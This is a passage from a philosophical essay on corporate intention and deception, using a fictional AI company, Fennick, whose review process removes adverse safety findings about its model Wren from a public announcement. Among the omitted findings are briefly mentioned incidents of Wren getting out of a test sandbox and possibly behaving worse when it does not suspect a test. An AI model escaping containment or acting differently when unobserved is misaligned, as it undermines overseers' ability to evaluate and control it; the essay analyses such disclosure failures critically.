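They agree that Fennick will gain from a false belief it causes if and only if all three claims are true. Readers who take the announcement as complete will believe that the tests found nothing serious. If the missing findings would have alarmed them, this false belief spares them the alarm, and the last claim says that Fennick benefits from that. (The last claim leaves out the benefit of avoiding lawsuits, because that benefit doesn't depend on what readers believe.)

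Research thinks readers will look up the full technical report, as researchers would. Legal thinks a sandbox incident won't alarm customers, however a plaintiff's lawyer might portray it. Communications thinks alarmed customers would stay anyway, because Wren is better than its rivals.

| | Taken as complete? | Findings alarming? | Omission benefits Fennick? | Fennick gains from a false belief? |
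| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | no | yes | yes | no |
| Legal | yes | no | yes | no |
| Communications | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, but all three teams reject the conclusion. If Fennick uses the premise-based procedure, it is committed to the view that it will gain from a false belief it causes, although no team believes this. The pattern comes from List and Pettit's example of three workers who consider giving up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. A majority accepts each reason for the sacrifice, but every worker opposes it.

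Now suppose that all three teams expect readers to look up the technical report, and that they agree on the other two claims. All three still reject the conclusion, but if Fennick uses the premise-based procedure, it now rejects the conclusion too. The company's view has changed even though the teams' opinions about the conclusion have not.

A real company would probably leave each question to the team that knows most about it, rather than let its researchers vote on how customers read announcements. The philosopher Lars Moen discusses such a procedure in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), using an example from Franz Dietrich and List. At Fennick, communications would decide whether readers take the announcement as complete, research would decide whether the findings are alarming, and legal, which knows when customers can cancel their contracts, would decide whether sparing them alarm benefits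 the company. All three answer yes, so Fennick reaches the same conclusion as before.

In this version, the company's view may be better supported than anyone's personal view, because each team rejects the conclusion only on the basis of an opinion about something outside its expertise. Moen calls such cases very special, and the exact pattern of disagreement is probably rare, but dividing questions by expertise is common.

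### From a judgement to an intention

Fennick's conclusion that it will gain from a false belief is only a prediction. A doctor may predict that she will earn more if her patient stays ill, yet not intend to keep him ill. If Fennick reaches this conclusion and publishes anyway, it at most accepts the false belief as a side effect, as the three heads do in "foreseen". That would be oblique intention, which is arguably enough for deception.

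In this example, though, communications does expect readers to be falsely reassured, because it accepts that they will take the announcement as complete and that the missing findings would alarm them. It denies only that Fennick will benefit. So the example doesn't quite show a company foreseeing something that nobody in it foresees. We can fix this by replacing the claim about benefit with the claim that no newspaper will report the missing findings first. If communications expects one to do so, each team again rejects one claim, and no team expects readers to end up with a false belief, but Fennick still does if it uses the premise-based procedure.

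But someone has to draw that conclusion. If the minutes record three accepted claims and nobody puts them together, Fennick is like a person who hasn't noticed what follows from her beliefs. Pettit thinks a group agent that accepts some premises will be disposed to reason from them, but for a functionalist this disposition has to show in the group's behaviour. Fennick might, for example, start preparing replies to angry customers. If someone does draw the conclusion and reads it out, the staff learn that their company expects to mislead people. They may still disagree, but they can no longer say the possibility never occurred to them.

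Groups can also form intentions by the premise-based procedure. The philosopher Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, imagines three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from a Chicago airport. They have agreed to take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each colleague thinks the train fails a different one of these conditions, so two of the three think it meets each one. The group therefore presumably intends to take the train when none of its members does.

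In the same way, Fennick could come to intend to publish six findings. It could come to intend to mislead readers only if someone put a proposal to do so on the agenda, and in "separate rounds" nobody has. On other accounts, a company's intentions lie in its policies or decision structure, and no vote is needed.

### What a chain of vetoes decides

Fennick's reviewers don't actually vote on claims about readers. They delete sentences, and one objection is enough. Their edits still produce something like the discursive dilemma:

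| | Keep findings 7 and 8? | Keep findings 9 and 10? | Keep at least one warning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | yes | yes | yes |
| Legal | no | yes | yes |
| Communications | yes | no | yes |
| Merged text | no | no | no |

Majority voting would have kept all four findings. Under the veto rule, Fennick published no warnings, although no team chose that. But it doesn't follow that this was Fennick's goal. The robot stands a bottle up wherever it is lying. If the researchers had written finding 9 in plainer language, communications would have kept it, and in "separate rounds" nobody would have looked for another way to remove it. In "designed", the executive might tighten the rules if warnings began to get through, which is more like what the robot does. Keeping warnings out is certainly her goal, but it isn't yet clear that it is Fennick's.

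If Fennick gave each team a veto, so that it accepted only unanimous claims, none of the three original claims would pass, because one team rejects each. But Fennick would conclude that it will not gain from a false belief, because all three teams agree on that. This is the opposite of the view it reaches by the premise-based procedure, although its staff hold the same opinions in both cases.

List and Pettit think that most groups couldn't get anything done if they required unanimity. Fennick requires it but can still get things done, because it cuts any sentence the teams disagree about. This rule always produces a finished text, but the text doesn't record what anyone believes. Legal, for example, deleted finding 7 while believing it was true. I think a series of vetoes like this determines what Fennick prints but doesn't give Fennick any view about what readers will conclude.

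This fits a more general criticism in *Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021), which argues that the conditions List and Pettit consider don't naturally describe real groups. The theorem is still correct, but we need separate evidence about how a particular company forms its views.

### Authorised and constructed voices

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit says that a group's members need a voice to follow that settles what the group believes and wants. The simplest arrangement, which he takes from Thomas Hobbes, is a single authorised spokesperson. What the spokesperson declares becomes the group's belief or goal, because the members have accepted that they will act on it. A press officer, by contrast, only reports what the company already thinks. If Fennick's chief executive had the spokesperson's role and declared that Wren was safe enough to release, that would be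 Fennick's view even if the researchers disagreed. Pettit concedes that a group like this might really be one powerful person with many helpers.

Few groups work that way. Hobbes thought members could follow the majority instead, but the discursive dilemma shows that a majority's views may be inconsistent. Pettit's remedy is a voice that the members construct for themselves, for example through a series of straw votes:

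1. They vote on an issue.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes.
3. If it is, they adopt it provisionally.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that clash.
5. They reject at least one of those votes.

No formula tells them which vote to reject, so they have to make up the group's mind as they go along.

In "separate rounds", nobody looks at Fennick's review as a whole. The coordinator applies a rule to the two edited copies, so although three teams contribute, the process is closer to Hobbes's majority voice, with vetoes in place of a majority, than to a constructed voice. Even a straw-vote check might not have helped, because it looks for contradictions, and Fennick's six sentences are consistent with each other and with everything in its files. To catch omissions, someone would have to compare what readers are likely to conclude with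 what the researchers found.

"Foreseen" comes closer to a constructed voice, because the three heads compare the draft with the final text and decide to let the final text stand. In "designed", the executive may have the authority to speak for Fennick on how it reviews announcements. But the staff can follow only what she tells them, and she has told them the rules, not her purpose, so on Pettit's account it is doubtful that her purpose is also Fennick's.

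Pettit does allow a group to have beliefs that its voice never expresses, if we need them to make sense of what it does. For example, a group that reasons from premises to a conclusion must in some sense believe that the premises support the conclusion. In "foreseen", we could perhaps attribute to Fennick the unspoken belief that readers will be over-reassured, since the people who approved the text all believe it. We have no reason to attribute that belief in "separate rounds", where the edits make sense without it.

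A group with a voice can also make commitments. If Fennick declares that it intends to publish its safety findings, it can't later say it was mistaken about its intentions, because the declaration created the intention. Pettit adds that where everyone expects people and companies to speak truthfully, a company that doesn't object counts as having committed itself to speaking truthfully. This may affect whether Fennick is to blame, even if it never intended to mislead anyone.

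### Whether group agents are real

Philosophers still disagree about whether a group that holds its own views has a real mind. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's view with an evolutionary account of how people coordinate their intentions.

One objection is that inconsistent majorities matter only to a group that already needs a single view. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes. Most want the diving, but most also want to keep each programme. Each viewer's preferences are consistent and nothing requires the three to agree as a group, so only the station has a problem, because it cannot satisfy all three majorities.

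Pettit can reply that judges, unlike the viewers, share a purpose that inconsistent rulings would frustrate. Townsend accepts that this explains why a group would face pressure to be consistent, but he doubts that it could respond to the pressure unless it were already an agent. He tentatively suggests that whether a group counts as a person also depends on how others treat it.

Like the viewers, Fennick's reviewers give their opinions separately and someone else combines them. But Fennick publishes the result as its own and bears the consequences. Customers and courts already treat companies as single parties that can make and break promises, so Townsend's worry is more serious for a new group than for an established firm.

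Roth thinks the discursive dilemma isn't enough on its own, and that Pettit also needs an argument that we can't do without group minds. One such argument could be that the best social science requires them. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, says that good social-scientific method often does require attributing intentional states such as beliefs to groups. Roth replies that serious rival theories explain the same events through individuals. Another argument could be that members have to make their group consistent if they want to achieve anything together. The dilemma then helps to show that the group's views are more than a summary of its members' views.

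Roth objects to this second argument because each of the three colleagues boards the train against their own judgement, which looks irrational. Pettit could reply that they have a good reason to follow the group's decision, such as a reward. But then we can explain the group's behaviour by each member's intention to follow the decision, and we have less reason to think the group has a mind of its own. This explanation is easy to give at Fennick, because the staff follow the review rules as part of their jobs.

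Moen goes further in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), arguing that we shouldn't attribute more minds to a system than we need to explain its behaviour, and that individuals' choices can explain what groups do. He notes that when there are three or more possible outcomes, anyone who sets the agenda or votes strategically can manipulate virtually any non-dictatorial procedure. Suppose the communications team cares most about keeping Fennick from concluding that it gains from a false belief. The team could vote against the claim that readers will take the announcement as complete, even though it believes the claim. The claim would then fail by two votes to one, and the conclusion would fail as a result. Someone could also put only the conclusion to a vote, and the teams would reject it unanimously. Moen concludes that even when people choose not to manipulate the procedure, the outcome reflects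 what they care about.

This works best when people can predict how others will vote and what will follow. Fennick's reviewers, working in "separate rounds", can't see each other's cuts, and none of them is trying to control the overall impression. But Moen's point about explanation doesn't depend on anyone being in control. Legal's reasons, communications' reasons and the coordinator's rule completely explain the announcement, so a group mind wouldn't add anything to the explanation.

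*Redundant Group Agency* adds that treating a group as an agent can make its behaviour harder to understand. Moen imagines a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cutting emissions, so they vote against the claim about warming, and the party officially denies something that every member believes. This is easy to explain by looking at the members, but it makes no sense if we think of the party as an agent that forms beliefs from evidence.

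List and Pettit acknowledge that members can vote strategically. To address this, they suggest choosing procedures that reward honest voting or encouraging members to care more about the reasons for a decision. Moen replies that the first solution works only in lucky cases and that the second assumes people behave better than they do. Individuals can also deny obvious facts when it suits them, but Moen points out that a person, unlike a party, doesn't contain other people who are lying to her.

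Pettit argued in 2014 that group agents are not fictions. Moen explains that Pettit considered three ways in which talk of a group's beliefs might be a useful fiction. It might be a short way of describing what the members believe, a way of treating some people's decisions as the group's, or a simplified model for predicting events, as when scholars of international relations treat a country as a single actor. Pettit answers that the discursive dilemma rules out a simple summary of members' views, and that a majority can't always supply a coherent view to treat as the group's. On the third, he thinks that a system we can successfully interpret as having beliefs and goals really has them. List and Pettit compare interpreting a group this way to explaining what a person does without describing her neurons. Moen objects that neurons, unlike employees, don't have plans of their own.

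Pettit's case seems better for the meeting than for the vetoes. Suppose Fennick's minutes record that the company expects to gain from a false belief, and it sets its sales targets accordingly. If new people replaced all three teams next month, they might keep working towards those targets, and an outsider could predict this from the company's recorded view without knowing anything about the new staff. Moen could still say that the new staff's intention to follow the minutes explains everything, but we can't predict what they will do from that intention without also knowing what the company decided.

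## Where a company's intention could be found

Everyone at Fennick intended something when the Wren announcement went out, even if it was just to finish the review on time. Whether Fennick itself intended readers to believe something false depends on what a company's intentions consist of. Some philosophers think they exist only in the minds of individuals. Others think they lie in a company's decision procedure and policies, its plans, or the systems it runs.

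### Individuals in their roles

The philosopher Butterfill (2025) describes three ways to explain an intention that several people share. It could be one mental state with several owners, as siblings share a parent. It could belong to a larger subject, such as a company, whose parts are themselves subjects. If neither is possible, it must be a structure of individuals' ordinary mental states. Moen's scepticism about group minds fits this third, reductive approach.

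Reductive accounts have to explain how people who act together differ from people who merely do the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Searle's example of people sitting on the grass who all run for shelter when it starts to rain. Actors performing a scene could make exactly the same movements, but they would be doing it together. Fennick's reviewers in "separate rounds" are like the people caught in the rain. Three teams that had agreed over lunch to keep the warnings out could have made the same deletions, but they would be more like the actors.

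The philosopher Seumas Miller explains joint action without appealing to group intentions. According to Shussett, in *Group Agency*, Miller reserves the word "intention" for what an agent believes she can bring about alone. In his account, people act jointly when each intentionally does something and correctly believes that together they will achieve an end that each of them has.

Fennick's staff presumably share the goal of publishing an announcement that is accurate, legally safe and readable. Nobody in "separate rounds" or "kept because it works" aims to over-reassure readers. The three heads in "foreseen" expect readers to be over-reassured but don't aim for it. The executive in "designed" does aim for it, but nobody shares her goal, so the staff don't jointly mislead anyone on purpose. In "left uncorrected", whether there is a joint goal depends on why people stay silent. The press office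 and the researchers have one if they agree to say nothing so that the good coverage continues, but not if everyone assumes that corrections are someone else's job.

Kirk Ludwig, another reductionist, gives ordinary employees a larger part in what the company does. Roth (2023) explains in a review of Michael Bratman's *Shared and Institutional Agency* that Ludwig thinks all members of an institution are agents of whatever it does, because some of them act as proxies for the rest. On this view, a junior lawyer who has never heard of Wren is one of the people who published the announcement. But people can do things without intending to, so her part in publishing it doesn't give her an intention to mislead. Ludwig's approach therefore seems to lead to much the same verdicts as Miller's.

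A reductionist can accept that a company can avoid having a bad intention by dividing the work finely enough, and can blame the executive instead. This is less satisfying once she has left, because the staff may apply her rules for another ten years, with the same effect on readers, without anyone intending it.

### French's decision structure

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979, and at greater length in 1984, that companies have intentions of their own. He located them in a company's "corporate internal decision structure", which includes a chart of who holds each position and with what authority, and rules, based partly on company policy, for recognising a decision as the company's. In his view, a company acts intentionally when the act results from this procedure and carries out company policy.

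French relies on the idea that an event can be intentional under some descriptions but not others. In his example, three Gulf Oil executives vote for the company to join a uranium cartel. The same event can be described as the executives voting or as Gulf Oil joining the cartel. One executive may have voted yes because he took a bribe, but Gulf Oil's reason for joining could still be one found in its policies, such as higher profits.

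In all five cases, Fennick intentionally publishes the six findings, because authorised people follow the procedure and company policy calls for vetted announcements. "Over-reassuring readers" is another description of the same event, and we need to ask separately whether it matches any policy:

- In "separate rounds", it doesn't.
- In "foreseen", the heads have the authority to decide, but the policies they apply concern lawsuits and readability.
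- In "designed", the executive's purpose is like the bribe if she kept it to herself. If a management committee approved a memo stating that the rules were there to keep bad news out, Fennick intends to keep it out.
- In "kept because it works", nobody has adopted a relevant policy. An unwritten policy of repeating whatever earns warm press would come close, but it concerns press coverage and not false beliefs.
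- In "left uncorrected", Fennick intends to leave the false belief in place if the press office has a policy of correcting only unfavourable mistakes. If nobody has considered the matter, there is no decision for French's rules to recognise.

French's account has a problem when a company breaks its own rules. Suppose Fennick's code of conduct forbids misleading the public. The heads in "foreseen" then violate company policy, so on French's account Fennick can't intend to over-reassure readers. Critics made a similar point about crime. If a company's charter forbids illegal acts, and the charter helps to define which acts are the company's, the company can never break the law.

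French's best answer is that a company's policy is the one it actually follows. The legal scholars Bant and Faugno (2024) draw on his work in this way in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, and look at policies both as written and as practised. If Fennick promotes managers whose announcements contain no bad news, that is evidence of a policy, whatever the code of conduct states. But then we can't tell what Fennick intends from its decision chart and rulebook alone, and we have to look at its behaviour.

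### Bratman's plans

Michael Bratman thinks intentions are parts of plans. Someone who intends to fly to Oslo on Friday has to get a ticket, can't accept a dinner invitation at home that evening, and will look for another flight if the airline cancels hers. She wouldn't have to do any of this if she merely expected to end up in Oslo.

In Bratman's example, two pilots each plan a raid that will kill the children in a school. One wants to kill them to terrify the enemy. The other wants to destroy the munitions factory next door and knows that the children will die. Unlike the factory bomber, the terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, will reject any other operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate them, and will change his target if they move.

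Small groups can share an intention. On Bratman's account, two people share an intention to wash the dishes if each intends that they wash them, and intends that they do so because of both intentions and in a way that fits both people's plans. This must also be common knowledge between them. Their plans can differ but must be compatible, so they don't share an intention if each insists on a different soap. The three heads in "foreseen" share an intention to publish in this sense, since legal's wish for a safe text and communications' wish for a readable one are compatible, but they don't share an intention to mislead.

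A company is too large for this account, because many employees never meet and some don't know what the others are doing. In his 2022 book, Bratman therefore adds what he calls social procedural rules. *Bratman on institutional agency* (Brown, 2025) explains that such a rule is a regular way of settling questions that people endorse as the standard to follow. If the rule favours an action, the institution intends that action. A core of people must share an intention to uphold the rule, but others may go along with it only because it is convenient or they have to. Fennick's coordinator could think the merging rule is foolish and still help produce the company's intention to publish.

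An institution can intend something without a matching shared intention among its members, and without a reason of its own. In Bratman's example, a medical supply company intends to send supplies to a certain country. Some employees want to reduce suffering, others want to keep promises to donors, and others think the law requires it. The company can intend to send the supplies without adopting any of these reasons as its own.

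Roth wonders whether something that plays the role of an intention really is one when the institution has few other mental states. Bratman replies that the attitudes of the people involved supply the background, and that institutional intentions are a distinct kind. This reply seems adequate for an intention to ship medicine or to publish six findings. It doesn't settle whether Fennick intends to deceive, because someone who deceives intentionally speaks in order to cause a false belief, and if Fennick publishes for no reason of its own, it doesn't publish in order to cause one.

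On this account, Fennick intends to publish in every case, but in "separate rounds" and "kept because it works" its rules produce no decision about what readers should believe. In "foreseen", the heads decide to let the text stand and only predict its effect on readers. In "left uncorrected", Fennick intends to stay silent only if its rules assigned someone to decide whether to respond and that person decided not to. "Designed" is harder because Bratman allows a rule to produce a decision with an aim attached, such as sending supplies in order to relieve suffering. Fennick could share the executive's aim if she has the authority to set aims for the review and uses it to set this one, but not if she only issues the rules.

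Brown argues that an attached aim is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting for a reason. Two companies might adopt the same green policy without stating why. If one has always put profit first and the other has a record of accepting lower returns to protect the environment, they probably have different reasons. A company can also state a false reason. Brown imagines an oil company that reduces its activity in a river delta, officially to protect birds but really to attract green investors. Similarly, Fennick's executive could write that the review rules exist "to keep announcements clear".

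Adding up individual employees' reasons doesn't help much in finding a company's intention. We could say that a company has a reason only when enough of its members have it, but Brown asks why the threshold should be 70% and not 71%. If every participant's reason counts, a single reviewer who cut finding 9 in the hope of fooling readers would give the whole company that reason. Brown concludes that we should explore attributing plans directly to institutions, without building them out of individuals' plans.

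### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues in *'Systems Intentionality'* (2024) that companies manifest their states of mind through the systems of conduct, policies and practices that they actually use. A system of conduct is a set of steps that work together towards some end. A practice is a habitual pattern of behaviour, and a policy is a more general expression of what the company values and wants.

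A cook can manage without a recipe, but Bant and Faugno argue that a company can pursue a purpose only through its systems, because it has no natural mind or memory. They therefore interpret the system itself, even if it is fully automated, rather than treating it as a clue to a hidden mental state. They also point out that systems survive changes of staff. When the main Rolls-Royce employee dealing with a corrupt executive at a customer company resigned, the remaining employees carried on in the same way.

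The Law Commission of England and Wales tested this theory on an example like Fennick's. A firm's head of customer relations knows that a debtor won't pay. Its finance director knows that the firm can't survive without the payment. Its chair knows neither fact and announces that the firm is a going concern, meaning it can stay in business. Bant and Faugno reply that their theory doesn't simply add together what different employees know. Under it, the company doesn't know that the statement is false if no process connects the three people's roles. But if the company's systems stop bad news from getting from the accounts department to the board, it makes the statement recklessly or with wilful blindness.

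Fennick's reviewers do belong to one process. The researchers put in all ten findings, and the person who does the last check sees only six. On Bant and Faugno's theory, Fennick intends to run this process and knows its main features. In Bant's phrase, a company cannot "sleep-walk a system of conduct". Intending to run a system doesn't by itself show that a company intends a particular result, but Bant and Faugno think we can infer that it does when the system can effectively produce only that result. The inference is stronger if the company means to run the system for a long time, serious harm is inevitable, and the company has left out any way of noticing and correcting that harm.

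In "separate rounds", the result isn't inevitable. In the earlier toy model, two teams remove all four adverse findings only about 32% of the time, compared with about 88% for five teams and about 98% for eight. It would be odd if Fennick came to intend the result just because it added more conscientious reviewers. But after a few years of announcements with no bad news, one would expect someone to have checked what the process was doing.

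In "foreseen", comparing the two texts is part of the heads' job, so what they learn counts as Fennick's knowledge, and Fennick is at least reckless. In "designed", the rule against restoring sentences is good evidence of a specific intention, without anyone needing to find out what the executive was thinking. Bant's theory differs most from the others in "kept because it works". Under it, a practice that nobody designed can also manifest a company's intention, so Fennick may intend to mislead its readers even though no one there has ever thought of doing so. In "left uncorrected", Fennick collects articles but has no procedure for correcting them. That omission could be part of how the system works, though a single week of silence is weak evidence.

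### Results that nobody is aiming at

Bant's *Corporate evil* argues that systems are inherently purposive, challenging the excuse that some wrongdoing was just "a problem with the system". But a system with a purpose can also have regular side effects. A baker who organises his work carefully may know that his ovens heat the flat upstairs every morning, but that isn't why he bakes.

A serious problem with inferring intention from a system's results is that every system has several. Fennick's review produces short announcements, fewer legal risks, a tired coordinator and over-reassured readers. These could all be equally predictable, so predictability can't show which of them Fennick intends.

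Bant and Faugno reply that genuine errors do happen, for instance when someone launches a system by pressing the wrong button, but that a company with an established system should have to produce evidence of a mistake. They also look at the safeguards a company chooses. A company that values honesty above profit will probably set up its automatic fee system to charge nothing without clear authorisation and to check for errors, while one that wants profit at any cost may let the system keep charging until an employee intervenes. Fennick similarly chose to let a single objection remove a warning.

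The point about safeguards is the better reply, but it mostly shows what a company is willing to accept. If the neighbour complains and the baker refuses to insulate his ceiling, the baker accepts that the flat will be hot. He still isn't trying to heat it, and he wouldn't turn up the ovens if it stayed cool. Likewise, a company that keeps a filter after learning what it does to readers may obliquely intend their false belief without aiming at it. Requiring the company to prove that it made a mistake makes sense in court, since the company has the records, but that rule only determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

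French can answer the objection more directly, because on his account a side effect is intended only if it carries out a policy. But to identify the policy Fennick actually follows, we need to know what it would do if readers weren't reassured.

### A test for what a company is aiming at

In Bratman's example, the terror bomber intends to kill the children, so he looks for ways to do it, adjusts when they move, and rejects plans that would save them. Roth reports that Bratman gives institutional intentions similar roles, such as securing means to an outcome and preventing the pursuit of conflicting goals. We can look for signs of these roles in Fennick's records to help find out whether it intended to deceive.

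| Question | Useful records | Evidence of an aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would Fennick change its wording if readers were not reassured? | Reader surveys, and the drafts from before and after them | Staff rewrite the text when test readers stay worried, and stop when they relax |
| Does it look for ways to reassure them? | Briefs for communications staff, meeting agendas, consultants' contracts, bonus targets | Someone has the job of finding reassuring wording |
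| Does it reject edits that would prevent reassurance? | Edit logs, including rejected edits and the reasons for them | Staff refuse a warning that is short, clear and legally safe |

Rejected edits are especially informative because they can rule out other explanations. Suppose a researcher rewrites finding 9 as "Wren's written reasoning may tell us less about what it is doing". If Fennick cuts this plainer sentence too, the reason communications gave for the first cut does not explain the second.

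The answer to all three questions is no in "separate rounds". Nobody would notice if readers stayed worried, and the plainer sentence would go through. The answer is also no to all three in "foreseen", because the heads would be content if readers guessed the truth. They deceive anyone only if accepting a false belief as a side effect is enough for deception.

In "designed", the executive would tighten the rules if warnings began to get through. To find out whether Fennick also aims to block warnings, we can ask what would happen after the executive left. If her successor let the rules lapse, the aim was probably hers alone. If the job comes with a bonus for favourable coverage, her successor might well tighten the rules too, and it is more natural to attribute the aim to Fennick.

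"Kept because it works" gives a mixed result. If readers stopped being reassured, the groups that used the procedure would lose their advantage, and over several years Fennick might drop it. Its behaviour therefore responds to what readers believe, but slowly. Nobody looks for better ways to reassure readers or rejects a warning because it is alarming. Copying and promotion sustain the procedure, whereas planning guides the terror bomber. This looks more like the selection behind a firefly's flash than like an intention, so on Krstić's account Fennick could deceive its readers here without intending to. Bant could reply that a company's way of planning needn't resemble a person's. But if gradual selection counts as intention, it becomes hard to say what a company's habits could produce that the company didn't intend.

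For "left uncorrected", suppose the newspapers had made the opposite mistake and wrongly reported that Wren had a dangerous fault. If the press office would have demanded a correction within the hour, Fennick monitors what the public believes and acts when the belief is unfavourable. A log of past correction requests would show whether it usually does this. It would be stronger evidence if someone had proposed correcting the favourable articles and a manager had refused because the coverage was going so well.

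Brown's oil company cares only about profit, but its green investors check on the birds, so it would change its plans if the birds kept dying. It would therefore pass a test of whether it aims to protect birds. This is a problem for the test if we want to know whether the company deserves praise, which is Brown's concern. It matters less for deception, because people can deceive as a means to something else, as a con artist does to get money.

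Missing records don't show that a company is innocent either. Bant and Faugno point out that when liability depends on finding a guilty individual, companies benefit if their leaders don't know what is happening, and that informal reporting lines can differ widely from the official chart. If Fennick's staff discussed readers' reactions only by phone, an outsider could still compare many announcements and see whether even short, legally safe warnings disappear.

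### Reassuring readers and deceiving them

An honest company can pass all three parts of the test. The maker of a safe children's medicine might rewrite its leaflet several times because test readers are still needlessly frightened. It intends to reassure them that the medicine is safe, which is true.

Fennick's case differs because the belief is false, but that isn't enough to show a deceptive intention. Mele wanted his son to believe that the keys were on the desk. They weren't, but Mele didn't know that. For Fennick to intend a false belief in the relevant sense, it must want readers to think that the tests found nothing serious while knowing that this is false, or at least without believing it.

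It isn't obvious when a company knows what its employees know. Brown describes a university department in which one member has sexually harassed another and neither has told anyone. Both know about it, but the department seems to have no evidence of it, despite its excellent system for handling complaints. Fennick's researchers, by contrast, included findings 7 to 10 in the draft they sent for review, so it is much harder for the company to claim it didn't know about them.

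The executive in "designed" had no belief about Wren's results, and Carson's definition of deception allows for that. If her aim is also Fennick's, the company intends to reassure readers regardless of the truth.

Another way to tell the two intentions apart is to offer the company an honest way to reassure people. Suppose Fennick's engineers repair the sandbox flaw in finding 8, and the outside tester confirms that Wren can no longer get out. A researcher proposes a sentence that reports both the incident and the repair, legal approves it, and test readers find it just as reassuring as silence. If Fennick only wants readers to be reassured, it has no reason to refuse the sentence. If it refuses anyway, it probably wants readers not to know about the incident.

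Accepting the sentence wouldn't prove that Fennick is honest, because a con artist would also accept the money as a gift. Finding 10 is a harder case. It can't be repaired, because no one at Fennick can truthfully rule out that Wren behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. If the staff know this and keep revising the text until test readers believe that the tests raised no such doubt, then they intend that false belief as a means of reassuring people.

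## What it takes for a company to assert, imply or speak insincerely

Fennick's readers believe that the safety tests found nothing serious. If Fennick told them so, it said something its own researchers knew was false, which is close to lying. If readers inferred it from six true sentences, it is harder to accuse Fennick of that. Whether Fennick came close to lying depends on what counts as a company's own message and what makes such a message insincere.

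### How a company makes an assertion

Philosophers generally recognise two ways for a group to assert something. In a collective assertion, members coordinate their actions, as when two scientists co-write an article or demonstrators shout a slogan in unison. In a proxy assertion, a term from Kirk Ludwig, the group asserts something through someone authorised to speak for it. Most company announcements are proxy assertions.

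*Group Assertions and Group Lies* presents two kinds of group assertion defined by Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who works on group knowledge and group lies. Members collectively assert p when they coordinate their acts so that they all reasonably intend to convey p together. A group asserts p by proxy when a spokesperson reasonably intends to convey p, has the authority to convey information on that subject, and speaks in virtue of that authority. The spokesperson doesn't need a script. Volkswagen's lawyer, for example, might improvise answers about a lawsuit on the company's behalf but have no authority to discuss its finances.

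On this view, a company can assert something that every one of its members rejects. Lackey accepts this and thinks it shows why groups should choose their representatives carefully. According to Hormio, she also distinguishes rogue spokespersons, who lack the authority for what they say, from bad ones, who are incompetent or negligent. Suppose Fennick's coordinator had added a seventh sentence to the announcement, "Our tests found no serious problems." The review rules let her merge deletions but not write new material, so she would have been a rogue spokesperson, and Fennick could disown the sentence. If her job had included writing new material, Fennick would have asserted it.

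The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the words, the author chooses the words and the sentiments they express, and the principal is responsible for the result. At Fennick, the web editor who posts the page is the animator, the researchers and reviewers together are the author, and the company is the principal. These roles fit the six findings well. But in "separate rounds" nobody chose to convey that the tests found nothing serious, so if Fennick is the principal for that message, the message has no author.

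### Asserting as taking responsibility

In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, the philosopher Neri Marsili objects that Lackey's definitions don't separate what a group asserts from what it only implies. His main example, "Misleading Smoke", is about the e-cigarette company with the exploding batteries, which he calls Nicotella. To keep deniability, the board tells the marketing division to make no claims about the device's safety, only about the smoke.

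Nicotella's board wants customers to conclude that its e-cigarette is safe. Marsili argues that on Lackey's definition the company has therefore asserted that the e-cigarette is safe, and since the board knows it isn't, the company has lied. He thinks this is the wrong result, because Nicotella has misled its customers without lying to them.

Lackey's definition may not have this result, though. It concerns what the spokesperson intends, and Nicotella's marketers may never have heard about the batteries. If so, they intend to convey only that the smoke is safe. Marsili's objection works if the board counts as the spokesperson or if the marketers are in on the plan. The same difference in intentions appears in "designed", where an executive wants to over-reassure readers but the people who publish the announcement don't.

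His other example avoids this difficulty if the people who write the label know the facts. A cosmetics company advises customers on its conditioner label to use the conditioner with the company's own shampoo, although its studies have found no benefit in combining them. The label implies that the two products work better together. Advice isn't an assertion, but the implied claim would still be one under Lackey's definition.

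Marsili's alternative builds on a suggestion by Deborah Tollefsen that asserting something means committing yourself to its truth. In his account, a speaker asserts p when she:

1. utters an expression whose content is p,
2. thereby presents p as true, and
3. thereby undertakes a commitment to p.

The commitment a speaker makes by asserting p has two parts. She has to give reasons for p if someone challenges it, and she is open to criticism or a loss of reputation if p turns out to be false. In a proxy assertion, the spokesperson takes on this commitment for the group and must have the authority to do so.

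If a journalist doubts that Wren refuses 98% of plainly harmful requests, Fennick owes her some evidence. If she asks why the announcement denied that there had been a sandbox incident, the press officer can truthfully reply that it didn't. So in Marsili's account, Fennick asserts only the six findings in all five cases, just as Nicotella asserts only that its smoke is safe.

The two companies still differ in what they intended. Nicotella's directors met, discussed the danger and chose advertisements that would hide it, which Marsili calls intentional deception. In "separate rounds", nobody at Fennick held such a meeting. Nicotella's example therefore shows that a company can deceive people with a true statement, but not that Fennick did.

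### Whose implicature is it?

Grice gave conditions for the kind of implicature that depends on how people normally cooperate in conversation. Roughly, by saying p a speaker implicates q when:

1. the audience presumes that she is cooperating, for example by giving as much information as the occasion requires,
2. the audience has to suppose that she believes q in order to make sense of her saying p, and
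3. she thinks the audience is able to work this out.

The first two conditions hold in all five cases, because readers presume that Fennick would have mentioned any serious problem it knew of. The third holds in "foreseen", because the three heads expect readers to reason this way, but it fails in "separate rounds", where nobody has thought about readers.

Grice also set a stricter requirement. He treated implicating something as a way of meaning it, and he thought a speaker means something only if she intends to produce a certain response in her audience. Barb meant that she wasn't going to the party when she answered an invitation by saying she had to work. The three heads would be content if readers guessed the truth, so they don't mean that the tests were clean, even though they know readers will take the announcement that way.

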